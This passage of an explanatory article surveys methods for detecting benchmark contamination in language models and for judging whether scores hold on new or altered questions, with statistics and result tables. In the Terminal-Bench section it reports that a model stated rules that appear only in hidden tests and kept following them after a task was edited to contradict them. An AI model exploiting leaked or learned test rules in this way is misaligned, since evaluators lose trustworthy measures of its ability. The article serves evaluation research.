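Suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In text A, the model gives eight tokens a probability of 0.5 and two a probability of 0.2. In text B, it gives eight tokens a probability of 0.8 and two a probability of 0.03. Both texts have a perplexity of about 2.4. But Min-20% averages the log-probabilities of only the two least probable tokens, so text A scores $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$ and text B scores $\ln 0.03 \approx -3.5$. By this measure, text A is more likely to have been in the training data.

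Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). A refinement called Min-K%++ compares each token with the alternatives at the same position. It replaces $\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ with

$$\frac{\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model at that point. This requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

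Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random training example above a random non-training one. Guessing gives 0.5. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. The training examples were Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the unseen examples were pages created after the start of 2023.

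### Reinforcement learning leaves a different trace

Reinforcement learning does not train a model to copy a fixed response, so a leaked question need not become more probable. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for signs that the model's reasoning had narrowed. A model rewarded many times for solving a problem one way may have difficulty solving it any other way.

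Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, always taking its most probable next token.
2. It then sees its own answer and a request to solve the problem differently.
3. A program calculates the model's uncertainty (entropy) at each token of the two answers and compares the two sequences.

With $E_1$ and $E_2$ as the sequences of entropies, the score is

$$\cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|, |E_2|)}$$

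The method pads the shorter sequence with zeros before comparing the two, and the second factor lowers the score when the answers differ in length. A high score means that the model answered in much the same way both times, which suggests that it was trained on the problem.

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek maths model, while perplexity and Min-K% were close to guessing. But two of the four tests used AIME, a maths competition with only 30 problems a year. Tao and colleagues leaked half of each year's problems, so each AUC on those two tests is based on about 15 leaked problems and 15 others, and has a standard error of about 0.11.

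### Detection at a realistic scale

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested twelve detection methods under conditions closer to those of a released model. They put 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, using about 2.5 million examples in all. Before each stage, they randomly set aside 250 examples each of maths, programming, instruction-following and general questions. They compared these with 250 examples of the same kind that stayed in the training data, so the two groups differ only in whether the model trained on them.

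The table gives AUCs averaged over the four kinds of example. The last row is for classifiers that read the text but never query the model.

| Method | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.540 | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.514 |
| Min-K% | 0.540 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.514 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.491 | 0.529 |
| Self-Critique | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.504 |
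| Best of nine text-only classifiers | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Min-K%++ had the best average AUC, 0.529, which is no better than the text-only result. The text-only result is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of nine classifiers, but the comparison still shows that little signal remains. Only the instruction-tuning data was noticeably detectable, with AUCs of about 0.61 on programming and 0.62 on general questions. Self-Critique performed about as well as guessing, even on the reinforcement-learning data it was designed for.

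Earlier tests gave better results partly because the models were trained repeatedly on little data. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a model on 10,000 examples for five passes, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80. With 100,000 examples, it fell to 0.50. Subtracting the score of an untuned reference model raised the AUC for 100,000 examples to 0.73, but added at most 0.02 on the full instruction-tuning data.

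Detection results are also inflated when the texts being compared differ in topic or date. Zhang and colleagues compared programming examples with general questions, neither of which the model had trained on, and perplexity still separated them with an AUC of 0.91. Anyone who believed that one group was training data would have mistaken this difference in topic for successful detection. Date-based splits, such as Shi and colleagues' old and new Wikipedia pages, have the same weakness, because a detector can do well on them by recognising newer names and topics.

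### One question or a whole benchmark

An AUC of 0.529 is useless for deciding whether a model trained on one particular question. It may still be useful for a whole benchmark, because small differences add up. If a detector is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC with $m$ suspect questions and $n$ unseen ones is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m + n + 1}{12mn}}$$

With 250 questions on each side, the standard error is 0.026, so an AUC of 0.529 is about one standard error above chance and could easily be luck. With 1,000 on each side, the standard error falls to 0.013, and the same AUC is about two standard errors above chance. Min-K%++ averaged 0.58 on leaks in instruction-tuning data, so even 250 questions on each side would give a clear result there.

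This calculation assumes that the whole benchmark leaked. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out what happens when only a fraction $\alpha$ of it did. Let $e$ be the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. To have an 80% chance of catching the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

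$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

questions, plus a large supply of unseen ones for comparison. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.29. The auditor then needs about 75 questions if the whole benchmark leaked, but about 7,500 if a tenth of it did. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so a leak of that size would probably go unnoticed.

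Even this formula underestimates how many questions are needed when samples are small. In nine experiments with suitable controls, using the number it gave led to a 1% to 74% chance of detection instead of 80%. Shihab and colleagues got more dependable plans by simulating the whole test on control data beforehand. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how large a leak would have to be for the audit to detect it.

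How easily a leak can be detected also depends on its form. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each leaked SQuAD question and compared it with a clean version trained without them. Paraphrases left a trace about 70% as strong as exact copies, and copies with shuffled words left one about 44% as strong. Leaking the answers alone left no detectable trace. Tests on the answer-only model did make the leaked questions look more familiar than the others, but so did tests on the clean model. Without the clean model, an auditor could have mistaken a difference between the two sets of questions for a leak.

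Auditors rarely have suitable comparison questions. These must come from the same source as the benchmark and never have been public, but most benchmark creators publish everything they have.

### Testing the order of the questions

One test avoids this problem by using the benchmark as its own control. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) notes that a benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model trained on the file may assign a higher probability to that order than to others, which there is no reason to expect from a model that never saw the file.

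The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the questions was equally likely when the creators published the file. In that case, the published order is just one more random shuffle as far as an uncontaminated model is concerned. An auditor calculates the model's probability for the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{1 + m}$$

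With 99 shuffles, an uncontaminated model ranks the published order first only one time in 100. This 1% false-alarm rate holds for any model, however well it answers the questions and whatever else it was trained on. No likelihood score for single texts has this guarantee.

A p-value of one in a billion would need a billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 blocks and shuffled the questions within each. They used a t-test to check whether the published order was more probable than the average shuffle. This version gives much smaller p-values for the same computation, though its false-alarm rate is only approximate.

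To test the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The method reliably detected the sets that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. These results are reliable only if the benchmark questions are exchangeable. If a benchmark's creators sorted its questions by topic, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order without having trained on it, because related questions help to predict each other.

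The test is also poorly suited to instruction-tuning data. Developers normally shuffle the records in a mixture, so a model could train on every question in a benchmark without any two appearing in their published order.

### Does an extra example help?

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, used another kind of comparison. Their method, CoDeC, measures how probable a model finds a question by itself and then again after another question from the same dataset. For unfamiliar data, the extra question usually helps by showing the format and style. For data the model has trained on, it adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The contamination score is the share of questions that become less probable:

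$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

Here $\Delta(x_i)$ is the change in average log-probability when the extra question is added. If 850 of 1,000 questions become less probable, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign.

CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. This figure is for whole datasets, so it is not comparable with the 0.529 for single examples in WildTrace. The unseen datasets were also published after the models' training data cutoff, so the result has the same problem as other date-based splits.

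A more basic limit is that CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score also rose for MMLU questions the model had not seen. They acknowledge that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data. A model that trained legitimately on GSM8K's training set could therefore get a high CoDeC score on the GSM8K test set. This makes CoDeC better suited to detecting training aimed at a test than to detecting leaked questions.

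### How often the methods are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other whole-dataset methods on 25 models, in cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the dataset. One, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several likelihood scores to test whether a suspect dataset is more familiar to the model than a comparison set it has not seen. The other, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses another language model to write the comparison set.

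The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), but the model had not trained on the data in most of the cases, so a detector that answered "not trained" every time would also have been right in most of them. The last column shows how many cases that detector would have got right.

| Method | Correct | Always answering "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 |
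| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 |
| Total | 201 of 335 | 220 |

CoDeC's total includes inconclusive scores, which count as failures here. Even so, only LLM Dataset Inference beat the constant answer, and not by much.

The method did best when the comparison set was a good match. On Pythia models, whose training data is public, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. On OLMo 2, it correctly detected the GSM8K training set but also reported training on the MMLU and DROP training sets, which the model had not seen, according to Zarzecki and colleagues. They used each benchmark's test set for comparison, which may differ from the training set in difficulty or style. Some of the DROP results could be right, since the developers of Olmo 3 found that FLAN can contain whole sections of DROP.

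Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because a benchmark has too little text to train a generator that imitates it well. With 2,000 texts per dataset, a classifier could usually distinguish real texts from generated ones without using the model under audit. When the generator had far more text to learn from, the method improved from 12 to 23 correct answers out of 32.

Zarzecki and colleagues also ran the two more practical methods on Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. The results suggested that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, but not Gemma 3, had been trained on GSM8K's training set. Given the false alarms on OLMo 2, this is weak evidence that they were.

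### Asking the model to fill in the blanks

Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorised a benchmark. In one test, they hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is correct and ask it for the missing text. Knowledge of the subject is enough to answer the question, but it is usually not enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option.

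Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran this test on six models with 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models exactly reproduced the hidden option 14.2% of the time, ranging from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 21.4% for Qwen3-235B. Some of these matches could be good guesses. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one may well be 30. The same test on newly written questions would show how often models can guess the hidden option.

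Reddy M and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence. It includes questions where the model restored a single missing word, which someone who has never seen the question can often do from context, and questions where the model's answer shared only half its words with the hidden option.

Recall tests are also sensitive to wording. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected maths problems that a Qwen model could complete word for word. When the problems were reworded, the completion test detected only 16.7% of them, and the detection rate of a test based on hidden parts of the problem fell from 92.7% to 21.3%. The paper's own method, which tracks how the answer develops across the model's internal layers, detected 63.1% of the reworded problems. However, it needs access to the model's weights, and the paper's "clean"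 problems came from newer datasets.

### Models that write out the rest of the test

Much stronger evidence comes from letting a base model keep writing after it answers a test question. People commonly test base models by showing them a few solved examples and then a new question, and the software normally stops the model after its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) removed that stop and checked whether the model went on to produce other questions from the same test.

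Some models reproduced benchmark questions and answers that they had not been shown in the prompt. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions, and reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

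| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

A complete match of this kind is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the text. WinoGrande is an exception because the benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce one sentence by slightly changing the other. All four models had "leak" rates of 13% to 14% on it, which the researchers do not treat as evidence of contamination.

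A match does not show that anyone leaked the questions on purpose, because a developer could have collected them by accident in a web crawl.

### The Anti-Hack score

The last column of the table is the researchers' estimate of how well each model does without credit for leaked questions. They mark every leaked question as wrong but keep the total the same:

$$\text{Anti-Hack} = \frac{\text{correct answers to questions not found to have leaked}}{\text{all questions in the test}}$$

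This is a cautious estimate because it assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked question without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.7, but only 6 of the 164 problems had not leaked, and the model solved all six. On GSM8K, its score drops from 91 to 17, although it correctly answered about 86% of the unleaked questions.

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the Anti-Hack average, but this does not show that it is the weakest of the four models. Without any leaks, it would probably score between 68.6 and 85.2. Its score could in principle be below 68.6, because the Anti-Hack score gives full credit for any leaked question that the search missed.

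### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

Recall can also show up in how a model carries out a task. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and grades the results with tests the agents cannot see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a 2026 report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

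*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and had it list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not mention vocal ranges, but the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

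An automatic judge found these cases, and some of the rules may have been sensible guesses. Vocal ranges, for example, are fairly standard in music teaching. It is much harder to explain as a guess why the model would follow an old rule that the task now contradicts. Even then, the model may not have read the tests. If its developers used these tasks for reinforcement learning, it could have learned the rules by being rewarded for attempts that followed them.

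### Why a lack of recall proves nothing

A model can benefit from leaked questions without being able to reproduce them. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the effect of a leak almost disappeared and then came back after fine-tuning. A model trained on paraphrases can't reproduce the original wording because it never saw it, even if its score rose a lot.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and some changes to the reference solutions. By the strict rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+. Someone who checked only HumanEval+ would have concluded that the model had barely seen these problems.

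## Do scores hold on newly written or altered questions?

Many models score lower on new or altered questions than on the originals, but few lose most of their score. In 2024, the worst-affected models lost 6 to 8 points on new grade-school maths problems, while the strongest lost almost nothing. In 2026, two coding agents lost 13 and 16 points when researchers changed the tasks of a public benchmark. A drop does not prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, and a difference of several points on a short test can be due to chance.

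Researchers make the comparison in three ways. The training cutoff in the last row is the date of the newest text in a model's training data.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| New questions written to match the old test | Memory of particular questions | The new set may be slightly harder |
| The old questions with details changed | Differences in the type of problem | The new numbers or requirements may be harder |
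| Questions published after the training cutoff | Leaks of the questions themselves | Topics and difficulty may change over time |

### A new test matched to GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of a given length and wrote an original one with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem, and the team discarded it if their answers differed. The team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

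GSM8K and GSM1k seem about equally hard for people. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, though only 14 people took part in this trial, so it could have missed a modest difference. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed and found similar scores on both tests. This is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, because one of the models, GPT-2, solved under 1% of the problems on either test.

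These are some of their results from mid-2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

To tell which of these changes are more than chance, treat the two tests as independent samples of questions. If a model scores $p_1$ on $n_1$ questions and $p_2$ on $n_2$ others, the standard error of the difference is

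$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For two tests of 100 questions each and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0016} \approx 0.057$. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points either way. A model could therefore score 85% on one test and 75% on the other even if the tests were equally difficult and it had memorised no more of one than the other. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and GSM1k's 1,205, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

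By this standard, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k, when chance alone would produce one or two. So the pattern is real, but the figures for individual models are less reliable than they look. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the test questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, trained on synthetic solutions, may have passed on the right reasoning steps without the questions. They also suggest that developers may have trained on data similar to GSM8K,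 or released the model version that scored best on it.

Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2 still got half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Changing the names and numbers

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose details could be changed. The earlier baker problem, for example, would become "A baker fills $x$ trays with $y$ rolls each and sells $z$ rolls", where $z$ is no more than $xy$. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and kept the numbers close to the range in GSM8K so that the arithmetic would not become much harder.

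Twenty-one of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they did on average across the altered tests. Changing only the names had little effect on average, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. A model that had memorised answers would show this pattern, but so would one that finds the new arithmetic slightly harder.

Statisticians disputed whether these drops were significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 altered scores with the original score as if the original score were exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that the original 100 questions are also a sample, and called for a test that allows for error in both the original and altered scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions. Writing more altered questions does not solve this problem, because even with 5,000 of them, the 100 originals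 leave a margin of error of about 8 points for a model scoring 80%.

That margin is probably too wide because it ignores that both versions use the same templates. If the model has no special familiarity with the original questions, the original test is a 51st way of filling in the templates, and its score should vary about as much as the other 50 do. The last column below divides the drop by the standard deviation of those 50 scores.

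| Model | Original | Altered, average | Standard deviation | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

The first three drops are too large to be easily explained by chance, while GPT-4o and Llama show no sign of a drop. But the drops in 21 models are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to use easy numbers, every model scores higher on them.

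Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed questions to make them harder, and these changes had much larger effects. In one question, about how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The five small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted them. Irrelevant details like this reduced GPT-4o's score from 94.9 to 63.1 and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4. Memorised answers cannot explain most of this drop, because GPT-4o's score had not fallen when only the names and numbers changed. Scores generally did not recover when models were shown eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail.

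### Questions newer than the model

Test makers can also add questions that are too new to be in a model's training data. LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues started in 2024, takes its questions from recent sources such as maths competitions, news articles and research papers. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced the same year, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that the model had trained on some of the earlier problems.

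The date when scores fall helps to separate leaked problems from harder ones. If contest problems became harder in September 2023, every model's score should fall from that month, whereas if problems leaked, each model's score should fall at its own training cutoff. This test works only for questions that are new in substance. A new contest problem can share its solution with an old one, like many of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

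Newer tests are often deliberately made harder. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the AI company Cognition tested current models on both versions of its coding benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
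| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |

The reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter, so lower scores were to be expected. But the drops were uneven, and models within 8 points of each other on the old version are 22 points apart on the new one. The models that fell furthest may have fitted the old version too closely, or larger tasks may reveal differences in skill that smaller ones did not. The two sets of scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

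A newer test can also have more mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software issues. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cited training leaks and flawed tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A model that solved 80% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score only 56%. Someone who compared that with 80% on an older test might wrongly blame the gap on contamination.

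Automatic generation makes it easier to replace a test. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from textbooks and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. Gemini worked out the solution steps before writing each question, so that Claude only had to verify each step. Experts found errors in 3% of a random sample of machine-learning questions and in none of the finance questions they sampled. Islam and colleagues cite higher error rates for two existing benchmarks, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. However, Gemini and Claude also took the tests they helped create, which may favour them.

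### Changing familiar coding tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo's MaxxBench, published in October 2026, tests coding agents on altered versions of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. It changes each task's requirements or starting code and updates the reference solution and tests to match. One change requires filenames in lower case. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models, using four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped by 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

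Kimi's drop is larger than chance would explain. Even if repeated attempts at a task added no information and the two sets of tasks were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 12 points for Kimi and 13 for DeepSeek. The real margins are smaller because both versions share the same underlying tasks and the models attempted each one several times, so DeepSeek's drop is probably real too.

It is less clear that either model had memorised the tasks. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group. A model therefore could not have learned those solutions from the projects' public code. Either the tasks reached the training data after DeepSWE came out, developers trained the models on similar tasks, or the altered versions are harder.

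Other work on coding agents shows how easily a change can lower scores with no leak involved:

- **Different starting code.** Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents the same task with the same tests, starting either from code by the original developers or from the agent's own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code.
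- **Different wording.** *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote SWE-bench issues to resemble real users' requests, which are usually shorter. The correct solution stayed the same, but success fell by 6.4 points on average. Informal style had little effect, so most of the loss came from missing information, such as what the user wanted the software to do.
- **Unstated requirements.** Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined a benchmark in which some hidden tests require names or file paths that the task never mentions. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one.

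Ding's result also shows that the effects of memory and difficulty can be hard to separate. Agents that reproduce the names in the original project have an advantage on tests with unstated requirements. An agent that remembers those names therefore finds the original task easier, but loses that advantage when the names change.

### Using other models to measure difficulty

The obvious way to measure difficulty is to test models that could not have seen the original questions. If they also do worse on the new version, it is harder. Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Müller and Martin Vechev turned this idea into a statistical test, ConStat, in 2024. They run a group of reference models on both versions and fit a curve $f$ that predicts a model's score on the original test from its score on the new one. The estimated inflation is

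$$\delta = S_{\text{original}} - f(S_{\text{new}})$$

where each $S$ is the suspect model's score. Suppose reference models typically score 8 points higher on the original coding tasks than on the altered ones. A model with 68% on the altered tasks should then score about 76% on the originals. If it scores 84%, then $\delta = 84 - 76 = 8$, so difficulty accounts for half of its 16-point drop. To find out whether $\delta$ could be chance, ConStat repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

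The comparison test can be a reworded version of the original benchmark, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark of the same skill. Using all three shows how broadly the model's ability generalises. Dekoninck and colleagues found inflated scores in several popular models, including versions of Mistral, Llama and Yi.

ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If those models also trained on the test, the curve will count part of the inflation as a difference in difficulty. Clean reference models are also hard to find, since a model old enough to be clean may fail nearly every question on a current benchmark, as GPT-2 did on GSM1k.

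The replication of MaxxBench included only two recent models and no clean reference models, so it can't separate how much of the score drops came from harder tasks and how much from familiarity with the original ones. Examining the failures would help distinguish the two. If an altered task requires lowercase filenames and an agent still uses the original capitals, it may be recalling the old task. If it tries to follow the new rule and breaks something else, difficulty is the more likely cause.

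### Did reinforcement learning improve Qwen's reasoning?

A freshly generated test helped settle a 2025 dispute over why a maths model's scores had risen. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning greatly raised a Qwen2.5 maths model's MATH-500 scores even when the rewards were random. Similar training did little for Llama models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain could hardly have come from learning new maths.

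Mingqi Wu and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could write the rest word for word more than half the time, but it could not do this on a newer benchmark. They then generated arithmetic problems with many steps, which no model could have seen, and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random rewards did not.

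Shao and colleagues had offered another explanation. Qwen2.5's maths models often reason by writing out Python code, and they are more accurate when they do. Random rewards made them do this more often, because of a bias in how the training algorithm limits its updates. On this account, the gains come from bringing out an existing skill and don't depend on leaked questions.

Both explanations could be partly right. The model's ability to complete MATH-500 problems is strong evidence that it saw them, but does not show how much of the gain came from remembered answers. The arithmetic problems are an imperfect control. They involve long calculations, while MATH-500 includes geometry, probability and algebra, so a method that helps on one may not help on the other. New competition problems of the same kind and difficulty would be a better comparison.

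### When the score does not fall

If a model's score holds on well-matched new questions, it probably owes little to memorised answers, even if some questions leaked. The Llemma maths models, for example, did about as well on the new questions in GSM1k as on GSM8K, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

A stable score on new questions does not show that the ability extends to other types of question. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR mysteries, it improved about as much on the other half but hardly at all on a different set of mysteries. Similarly, training a model on thousands of grade-school math problems should improve its scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k. Such training on the test task raises scores on a new test in the same format as much as on the old one.

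New questions can detect it only if they differ in a way that the training did not cover, as IFBench's constraints do. They can also require more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 maths questions with one extra condition. It then did slightly better on new questions with one extra condition, but worse on questions with two.
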